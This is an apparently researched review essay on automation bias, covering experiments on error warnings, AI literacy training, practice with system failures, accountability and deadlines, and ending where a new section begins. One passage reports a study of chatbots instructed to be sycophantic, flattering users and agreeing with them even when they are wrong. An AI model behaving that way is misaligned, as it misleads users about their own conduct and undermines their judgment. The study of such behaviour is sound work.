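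Professionals can also show strong automation bias in familiar work, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners, so a lack of stakes cannot explain these errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

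In contrast, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found in *What is Human in Judgment?* that West Point cadets relied on an algorithm more appropriately than the general public did. Overall, expertise and a stake in the outcome probably reduce automation bias without eliminating it. Like online workers, radiologists with a long list of scans have an incentive to work fast.

A remedy could affect the accuracy of experts and online participants differently even if both groups switched answers at the same rates. An expert who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases alone would disagree with wrong advice in 95 cases and with right advice in 45. If the expert switched to the wrong advice in 30% of the 95 cases and to the right advice in 60% of the 45, about 948 decisions would be right. With the warning that halved both rates, about 949 would be right. The same warning reduced the number of right decisions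 by 42 for the less accurate person in the original example.

Experts may also make better use of a warning because they know how to check the suggestions. An online participant who cannot read a mammogram can learn from a warning that some suggestions are wrong, but cannot tell which ones. They may only be able to respond by trusting all the suggestions less.

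## Warnings and information about errors

The simplest awareness intervention is a short notice that the system makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such notices in three experiments, using a task people can do well on their own.

Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. After practising the rule, participants classified 60 pictures, each with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 50 pictures and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. The researchers then had participants classify 25 more pictures without the AI, to see whether they would keep making its mistake.

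A warning should work well under these conditions. In the third experiment, people who saw no suggestions misclassified only 4% of the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. If someone who is right 96% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the person will be right six times out of seven. Participants should therefore almost always have trusted their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI.

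The table gives the share of these pictures that each group misclassified. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

| Group | People | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told that 80% of the advice was right | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 59 | 29% | 19% |
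| Experiment 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning but never any AI advice | 78 | 4% | 6% |

### Telling people the error rate

In Experiment 1, all participants were university students who read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors classify samples. One group also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. These figures were rounded, as the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time.

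The three groups differed significantly overall, but only one pairwise comparison was statistically significant. Students who knew that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer errors than uninformed students on the last five of the ten pictures that the AI got wrong. Students who had read the 80% figure did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy rate, but this experiment does not show that doing so works better.

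Some students had learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and others that mostly light cells did. Which of these arbitrary rules they learned also affected how many errors they made. When Vicente and Matute accounted for the rule in a separate analysis of the pictures with AI advice, the three information groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.068).

The uninformed students had a fairly accurate idea of how often the AI failed. Asked at the end, they guessed on average that 22% of its suggestions had been wrong, which was closer to the truth than the guesses of either informed group. Yet they had followed 29% of its wrong suggestions. They failed to use what they knew about the AI's reliability when a suggestion contradicted the picture in front of them, much as Skitka's students followed their aid even though they underestimated its reliability.

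However, the average may hide differences between people. The students varied widely, so some must have followed most of the wrong suggestions while others followed few or none. In Experiment 3, participants who followed more of the wrong advice also tended to think the AI was more accurate. The people who copied the AI may therefore have been the ones who overestimated its accuracy, even though their group's average guess was about right. Participants also gave their estimates after the task, and their view of the AI may have been less realistic while they were following its advice.

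### A general warning

Experiment 2 tested a warning without numbers on 198 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible", can be biased and can make wrong recommendations.

People who had read the warning made significantly fewer errors on the pictures that the AI got wrong, and the benefit persisted after the researchers switched the AI off. They were also more likely to say that they had noticed the AI making errors (93% compared with 82%). Whether the AI missed the disease or diagnosed it in a healthy patient made no significant difference, although Vicente and Matute had expected people to resist the AI more when it missed the disease.

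Experiment 3 repeated the test with the same warning and new participants. This time, the warned group followed almost as much wrong advice as the unwarned group. Both groups made far more errors than people who had no AI to consult.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from copying the AI's mistake later, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never had advice. Testing whether the warning helped requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and the difference between them (15% compared with 24%) was not statistically significant, so the result suggests some protection but does not establish it.

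One possible reason the same warning had different effects is that people in Experiment 3 also read a note explaining that the AI might be on or off, which may have distracted them from the warning. But chance is enough to explain the difference. In a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the reduction in errors was 12.5 percentage points in Experiment 2 (95% confidence interval 3 to 22) and 3 points in Experiment 3 (−9 to 15). These intervals overlap a great deal. Across the two experiments combined, the reduction was about 9 points (1 to 16).

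The general warning therefore probably helps a little. In Experiment 3, the AI raised the error rate among people without a warning from 4% to 35%, so a 9-point reduction would remove less than a third of the increase. People could also see the right answer for themselves in this task.

### More checking without better decisions

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a warning changed how people checked but did not change how well they decided. The 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants rated by a dashboard. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening applicants' individual background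 pages.

The experiment crossed three sets of instructions with two levels of data aggregation. The control group read only how to use the dashboard. The error group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The responsibility group read instead that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that the decision was theirs, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Within each group, some people saw a single percentage score for each applicant and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

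People in the error group checked more by some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. The reminder of responsibility did not significantly increase any measure of checking, even though it explicitly required people to verify. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated, so the reminder may have added little.

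Decisions did not improve. The error group chose an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group and 4.16 and 4.19 in the responsibility group. None of these differences was statistically significant. The way the dashboard displayed the ratings did not affect decision quality either.

Part of the explanation is that the task was easy. Every group scored above four out of five, which left little room for improvement. Also, the only significant increases in checking for the second job were in people's use of the chatbot conversations, which could not reveal the dashboard's errors. The warning seems to have prompted people to look at more material without helping them choose what to look at.

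The error group also didn't spend longer on the applicants overall. Their average times for all the applicants' pages add up to 231 seconds for the first job, compared with 310 in the control group, and 337 seconds for the second, compared with 344 in the control group. They opened more pages in the same time or less, so they spent less time on each one. Manzey's students had already shown that people can open all the right evidence and still miss what it means.

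Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked more tended to choose better applicants. This could mean that checking improves decisions, or that careful people check more and also choose better. The error group's results provide no evidence that extra checking in response to a warning improves decisions.

The warning raised people's opinion of their own decisions, which the error group rated at 4.26 on a five-point scale and the control group at 3.72. This could be a problem in practice if professionals who feel they have been careful become less willing to reconsider a decision.

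It is also unclear which part of the message made people check more, because it combined the warning about errors with an explanation of how the system worked and an instruction to verify. The responsibility group's instruction to verify had no detectable effect on that group's own account of the law, so the information about errors may have been important, but confirming this would require an experiment that tests the parts separately.

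### Whether warnings cause general distrust

Vicente and Matute cite some evidence that warnings cause general distrust, which can prevent more right decisions than it produces. In a study by Gaba and colleagues, participants were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Kim and Song found that people who knew an AI's error rate or accuracy rate trusted it less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who knew neither. But accepting fewer recommendations is harmful only if the rejected ones were good.

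Vicente and Matute's own results are more reassuring. In Experiment 3, people working without the AI misclassified 13% of the pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, a mix on which the AI was always right. With its advice, the error rate was 3% for unwarned people and 5% for warned people, so warned people still accepted most of the good advice they needed. That could be because the warning had little effect in that experiment. But in Experiment 2, where the warning did reduce errors on the pictures that the AI got wrong, both groups misclassified about 6% of the pictures with the 40/60 mix, so it seems to have made people more selective rather than more suspicious of all the AI's advice.

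*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used a lie-detection experiment to test whether people adjust to the quality of a particular system. Participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. They earned money for identifying the real person. After giving their own answer for each transcript, they saw an AI's guess and could keep their answer or switch.

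The researchers selected from GPT-4's guesses to create three advisers, which were right in 20%, 40% and 60% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 33%. Only some participants knew how accurate their adviser was.

People who did not know that their adviser was 20% accurate gave final answers that were significantly less accurate than their own first guesses. Disclosing the adviser's accuracy prevented this loss. The 60% accurate adviser made people significantly more accurate, and they relied on it to a similar extent whether or not they knew its accuracy. People with the 40% accurate adviser did not improve even when they knew its accuracy. When they did not know it, they did slightly worse, though the decline was not statistically significant.

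Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be. Their expectations were too high for the two weaker advisers but about right for the best one, which explains why the published accuracy figures changed behaviour only in some cases. People do not seem to distrust a system just because they are told it makes errors. Participants who saw a published accuracy of 60%, meaning the system was wrong four times in ten, went on using it just as much.

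This is good evidence that accurate figures can correct over-reliance caused by inflated expectations. It is less clear that they help when a system is usually right. A single accuracy figure is enough to justify ignoring a system that does worse than random guessing. But a doctor whose system is right 95% of the time should accept most of its suggestions, and the overall figure does not help the doctor find the few that are wrong. Participants in the lie-detection experiment had also given their own answers before seeing the advice, which many professionals do not do.

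### Warnings on chatbots

People may also distrust a chatbot and still act on what it writes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

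One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the conversation the whole time:

- The basic label stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy label added that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong".
- The strongest label also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The other two labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These labels did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising.

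The strongest label had similar estimated effects on what people thought of the chatbot and how it influenced them. It reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. The confidence interval for the second effect extends to 0.20, so the experiment cannot rule out a reduction larger than 0.15, the smallest effect of interest Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen in advance. The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer, because the interval for the strongest label excludes an improvement of that size. The labels had small effects at best, and there is no good evidence that they changed what people intended to do.

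An argument with a friend has no correct answer, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. But it is relevant to the common assumption that a warning that lowers people's trust in a system will also make them rely on it less. If a study measures only whether people say they trust a system, a warning could easily appear to work without changing their decisions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects people's deliberate judgment of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared about. The labels did not reduce that feeling, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, people may believe the warning but think it applies to others. Or a label could make people more willing to rely on the system by giving them a false sense that they understand it. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

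People may also fail to recognise the behaviour that a warning describes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a study in which 24 people worked on problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Half noticed no difference, and many of the others attributed it to how they had worded their own questions. Such users could take a warning about sycophancy seriously and still not recognise it when it occurs.

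Labels can work in other settings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that fact-checkers' warnings make people less likely to believe or share false content. They think flattery may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves. Another difference is that a fact-checker's label identifies a particular claim as doubtful, while a banner about a chatbot applies equally to its good and bad answers.

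### Wording, timing and repetition

The evidence on how to word accuracy information is mixed. Lacson and colleagues, whose work Vicente and Matute summarise, found that people used an automated aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song compared the same two descriptions and found no difference. In Vicente and Matute's own experiment, the error rate looked more effective than the accuracy rate, but the difference was not significant. There is a weak case for stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, since doing so takes no extra effort.

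The content of a warning may matter more than how the error rate is phrased. The AI in the tissue experiments was wrong about every picture with one mix of colours and right about all the others. A stated error rate of 20% suggests that errors could occur on any picture. If a notice had said that the AI misclassifies samples with a slight majority of light cells, participants would have known exactly when to check. Vicente and Matute did not test such a notice, and developers can write one only if they know where the system fails. If they do, the notice should let people check the risky cases without becoming suspicious of the rest. Showing the system's confidence in each case has the same aim.

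When people see the warning also matters. Vicente and Matute showed theirs once, before the task, and had the AI give correct advice on the first ten pictures. In Experiment 1, uninformed students followed more wrong suggestions in the second half of the AI's errors than in the first, while informed students stayed about as cautious as before. In Experiment 3, errors rose in both the warned and unwarned groups.

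This is the only direct evidence here on whether the effect of warnings fades, but the task took less than 15 minutes, and a hospital needs to know what happens after months. If each correct suggestion raises people's trust a little, as Manzey and colleagues propose, thousands of them could erase the effect of a warning given on the first day of work long before the system makes a serious mistake.

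Kupfer and colleagues recommend that companies regularly remind people of possible errors, but they gave their own participants only one set of instructions. The banner in the sycophancy experiment stayed on the screen throughout each conversation and still did not change people's intentions, so constant visibility is not enough. People may also stop reading a notice that never changes. A useful study would compare a permanent banner with an occasional reminder that includes a recent error from the same system, which would give people new information each time.

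The participants in these experiments were mostly students and people recruited online. Professionals are better able to check the advice, but a radiologist who has used diagnostic software for years already knows that it makes mistakes, so a general warning may add nothing. Vicente and Matute also cite work in healthcare by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues as evidence that encouraging negative attitudes towards AI doesn't reliably stop people accepting wrong advice. A warning is more likely to help professionals if it contains something they don't know, such as the kinds of patient for whom the system often fails.

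## Training, practice with failures and accountability

A course can do more than a short warning by teaching people about automation bias, explaining how AI systems work and where they fail, or letting trainees practice with a system that fails when nothing is at stake. Employers can also hold people accountable for their decisions, which requires no teaching.

Teaching people about automation bias may help them notice when they are accepting advice without checking it. Teaching them about AI should give them a more realistic idea of how often it is wrong and, ideally, of which answers to doubt. Practice with failures gives trainees a reason to believe that the system can fail, and some experience of finding a fault without its help. Accountability makes the consequences of a mistake more serious for the person who makes it, so they may check advice they would otherwise have accepted.

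### Teaching people about the bias

Skitka describes an early test of such teaching in the same NASA report as the joystick and gauges experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the results in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. In this study, 144 students flew the same simulated aircraft with the same kind of imperfect aid, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that it could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

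The researchers gave three versions of the training:

- The usual training told students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map.
- The second version told them that they must check every instruction.
- The third also required them to check everything, but added that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, explained omission and commission errors, and described how to prevent them.

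Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check everything and 2.59 for those who had learned about the bias. The students who had learned about the bias therefore made about a third fewer commission errors than those with the usual training, although they had just as much to do. We would expect this if ignorance is part of the problem. But these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

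None of the three versions of the teaching made a significant difference to omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Later accounts sometimes leave this out. Kupfer and colleagues, for example, write that the students who learned about automation bias performed better than the others, without distinguishing the two kinds of error.

Even the effect on commission errors is less certain than it first appears. Skitka reports that the students who had learned about the bias made significantly fewer of these errors than both other groups. But they had also been told to check everything, so the effect of the teaching can be isolated only by comparing them with the group that received that instruction without the teaching. In a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size, they made 0.72 fewer errors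 than that group (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.7) and 1.25 fewer than the group given the usual training (0.4 to 2.1). The teaching and the instruction together probably helped, but it is unclear how much the teaching contributed.

A lesson might help students reject wrong instructions without helping them notice events that the aid misses. A wrong instruction appears on the screen, which can remind a student of the lesson and prompt a look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, the student gets no such reminder and has to keep watching the gauges and map throughout the flight to catch it, even though the aid usually makes this unnecessary.

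The study did not report whether students who had learned about the bias also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions, so the lesson may have made them suspicious of the aid in general. They also flew straight after the training, whereas a pilot or a doctor would have to remember the lesson for months.

Two other measures in the same experiment had no detectable effect. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and they made about as many errors as the students who did not. The word appeared whether the advice was right or wrong, as the banners on the chatbots did.

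Adding a second person did not help either. Skitka had considered that a colleague might catch what the first person missed, but also that people often make less effort in a group. The report cites an experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone. However, the co-pilots in Skitka's study were hardly free to watch the gauges because they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A colleague with no other task might be more useful.

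### Practice with failures

Students in the flight simulator had only heard that the aid could fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing a failure helps, using a simulated life-support system that Manzey also used in later experiments. All 24 participants heard that the diagnostic aid might make mistakes, but only one group received wrong diagnoses from it during training.

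That group then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the group that had only received the information, but it did not look at the system's readings more often while the aid reported no fault.

It is less clear whether the practice also reduced errors. Only about one in five participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test afterwards. With so few errors in such a small experiment, only an extreme difference between the groups would have been statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practice with wrong diagnoses improves verification, but not that it reduces commission errors.

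Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested practice with the opposite failure, an aid that misses faults. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. Each student dealt with ten faults during training. The aid detected all ten for half the students and missed two for the other half. After each 20-minute session, the experimenter told the students whose aid missed faults how well they had detected faults themselves.

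The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only received information failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The students who had practised had been watching more closely from the start. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened an average of 19 readings a minute, while the others opened 14.

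The difference had almost disappeared at the second miss, when 22% of one group and 18% of the other failed to notice. The unpractised students had learned from one failure during the test roughly what the others had learned in training. In a hospital or control room, that first failure could injure someone, which is the main argument for letting people experience it in a simulator.

Practice with missed faults had no effect on commission errors. Overall, 74% of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end, at about the same rate in both groups. While the aid was right, both groups had checked only about 60% of the relevant readings.

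In these two studies, people who experienced one kind of failure became more careful about that kind only. This is reasonable, since a system whose alarm misses faults may still give excellent diagnoses. But it means trainers have to include a failure of every function that matters. That is feasible for an aid with an alarm and a diagnosis, but would be much harder for a general chatbot, which can invent a source, misread a test result or leave out a relevant illness.

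Practice also shows people how often a system fails. The students who experienced misses saw the aid overlook two faults in ten, while the others knew only that failures were possible. Bahner and colleagues did not include a group that only read this failure rate, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing the rate rather than from experiencing the misses. The figures in Vicente and Matute's experiments had modest effects, so a number alone is unlikely to have reduced omission errors from 80% to 18%. But the tasks were very different, and each of Bahner's groups had only about a dozen students.

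It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because both groups took the test on the same day they trained with the aid. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail, and found that seeing failures had the stronger effect. The effect of one failure might therefore last through a fair number of correct diagnoses, though perhaps not through the thousands that a radiologist sees in a year.

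### Teaching people about AI

Courses in AI literacy are broader and usually explain what a system can do, how to use it and how to judge its answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial they ran with doctors who had taken such a course.

The 44 physicians, recruited from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to word questions to them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference materials.

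Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes how reviewers scored the physicians. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

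Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, although the two groups received different advice on only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the overall score by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. The effect may have been larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since some never consulted it.

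Some of this difference may not be due to automation bias, because the comparison group also benefited from correct advice. But in the trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points, so the loss of correct advice probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Most likely, many of the physicians who were shown errors accepted them, despite 20 hours of training and an average of more than 12 minutes per case.

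Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that this training does not remove the bias, but not how much the training helps. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, which would make the course very valuable, or they might have lost the same 14. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only AI-trained physicians, so it cannot answer this question either.

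To answer this question, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups a mix of correct and flawed advice. Medical schools could do this as they introduce such teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI before working with a chatbot. If a school taught half a class in the autumn and the other half in the spring, the second half would serve as a comparison group until their turn, and every student would still get the course.

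### Cadets and the public

The survey by Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with the general public, so it includes people without the training, but they differ from the cadets in many other ways.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy took part in a task where they judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the taper of each aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft in partly obscured pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each.

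After most of their answers, the cadets received a recommendation from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also told the cadets either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way.

The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two error rates in the table cover only the easier rounds, because people could always see the right answer in them.

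| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

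The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how easily wrong advice misled people, because about half the rounds included had correct advice. By either measure, the cadets made less than half as many of these errors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice almost as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1%). They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. Rejecting correct advice would matter in combat, and they give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

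The published counts do not support that conclusion. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice, or nearly nine in ten of those 258 rounds. If cadets were right as often as they had been during practice, they would have disagreed with correct advice only about 60 times. Most of the 229 were probably rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The same problem affects the public's figure, so the survey does not show whether the two groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice.

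The difference on wrong advice looks more reliable, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology, decision-making and working with AI. The cadets also showed good judgement by changing their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested than when it had not (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The public treated both advisers alike.

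Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. One of several other possible explanations is that the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell two aircraft apart have little reason to trust their own answer over an adviser's, so it may be sensible for them to switch.

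Kahn and colleagues tried to account for such differences with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. Cadets still had about 60% lower odds of switching to wrong advice, although the confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 80%. Practice scores did not predict errors. But a score from five rounds is a crude measure of ability, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the cadets' advantage.

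The regression also counts against one version of the training explanation, that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. People with a stronger AI background did not make detectably fewer errors, so something else about the cadets must account for most of the remaining difference. It could be their training in making decisions, but it could also be the kind of person West Point admits, or greater interest in a military task.

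The two groups are also harder to compare because the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. They are right about recognition, but people's willingness to accept an algorithm's advice could well have changed in that time.

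Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would remove some of these problems, since both groups would have passed the same admissions process and could take the survey in the same month. Assigning a course at random would again be the best test. Until someone does this, the West Point results are encouraging about cadets but are weak evidence of how a course would affect other people. Many states have nevertheless endorsed a declaration calling for such training in their armed forces.

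### Whether a little knowledge makes things worse

*Bending the automation bias curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn's original analysis of the nine-country survey, gives a reason to be careful about short courses. People with the least AI background were slightly more inclined to avoid the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

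This may help explain why AI background did not predict errors in the later regression, which tested for a steady rise or fall and could miss a curve that rises and then flattens or falls.

If learning moves people along the same curve, an introductory course could make someone who distrusts AI over-reliant on it, and a longer course might be needed to correct that. But the survey compared different people at a single time. Those with a little AI background may have differed from the rest in age, occupation or enthusiasm for technology, so teaching the basics to a sceptic would not necessarily make them over-reliant.

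Only one-fifth of the survey's measure of AI background came from respondents' knowledge, tested with two factual questions. Another two-fifths came from their experience with AI tools and programming, and the remaining two-fifths from how much they had heard or read about AI. Just 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions correctly. The survey is therefore better evidence about people who have come across AI than about people who understand it, and a course that teaches where a system fails might have quite different effects from reading about AI in the news.

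### Accountability

An aid can make people feel that the decision is no longer theirs. In the first experiment in Skitka's report, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match) and missed more events that it didn't announce (0.44). The students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than what had caused it. Still, the result suggests that a stronger sense of responsibility might reduce these errors.

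Making people feel accountable is difficult. In the cockpit study mentioned earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

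A second flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also from 2000, had a more positive result. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The two studies may differ because of what people already had at stake. Airline pilots are already responsible for the safety of their aircraft, so a researcher's instruction adds little, whereas volunteers in a simulator normally answer to nobody. If so, accountability would help most where people now face no consequences, and least among doctors and officers, who may already face an inquiry or a court after a serious mistake. This explanation does not fully fit Kupfer's own experiment, where recruiters did not check more after a reminder of their legal responsibility, even though most were students with nothing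 to lose. But the reminder was only a few lines of text, and nobody questioned them about their choices.

Accountability may also matter more when the system is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their results. Perhaps the accountable students checked more when they saw how often the aid was wrong. It is less clear whether they would have checked an aid that failed once in a hundred cases, since it would have given them little reason for suspicion.

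Accountability could increase automation bias, depending on what people have to answer for. If a hospital asks doctors to explain every decision to overrule a diagnostic system but never asks why they accepted its advice, accepting becomes the safe choice for the doctor, whatever the evidence shows. A fairer rule would also require reasons for some accepted recommendations, chosen at random so that doctors could not predict which.

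Such reviews would also find errors that otherwise go unnoticed. If the hospital investigates only when a patient is seriously harmed, most doctors who skip checks, like the one in the earlier prescribing example, will never have to answer for it. Reviewing a sample of ordinary prescriptions would reveal the habit before it injured anyone, but someone would need time to do this.

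## Time limits

Supporters of redesign often assume that people accept wrong advice because they are in a hurry. Researchers have tested this by measuring whether people rely on the system more when given a deadline. Their results conflict, partly because a deadline can change reliance in several ways.

### How a deadline could change reliance

Someone making an assisted decision has to look at the evidence, read the advice and compare the two. Without enough time, they have to skip a step. If they skip checking the advice against the evidence, they will accept more advice, both right and wrong.

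People under time pressure might also rely on whatever is quickest to use. A number or a coloured light takes almost no time to read, so a deadline should make people rely on it more. Reading a long explanation takes longer than forming a first impression, so a deadline could make people ignore the explanation and go with their own view. The same ten-second limit could therefore increase reliance on a one-word diagnosis and reduce reliance on a chatbot's three-paragraph answer.

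Deadlines also make people's own judgments worse, which changes how often they disagree with the system. In the earlier example, a person who would get 800 of 1,000 decisions right alone received advice that was right 900 times. They disagreed with the advice 260 times, and it was right in 69% of those cases. If a deadline lowers the person's own score to 700, they will disagree with the advice 340 times, and it will be right in 79% of those cases. They will change more answers even if they are no more willing to accept the advice when they disagree with it, and it would be sensible for them to accept it more often.

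Counting only harmful switches can then make a deadline look slightly beneficial, even when it leads to fewer right final decisions. A person who is right 700 times has only 70 right answers that wrong advice could overturn, compared with 80 before. If they still make 30% of the possible harmful switches and 60% of the possible helpful ones, harmful switches fall from 24 to 21, but right final decisions also fall, from 884 to 841.

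### Ten seconds to judge a tissue image

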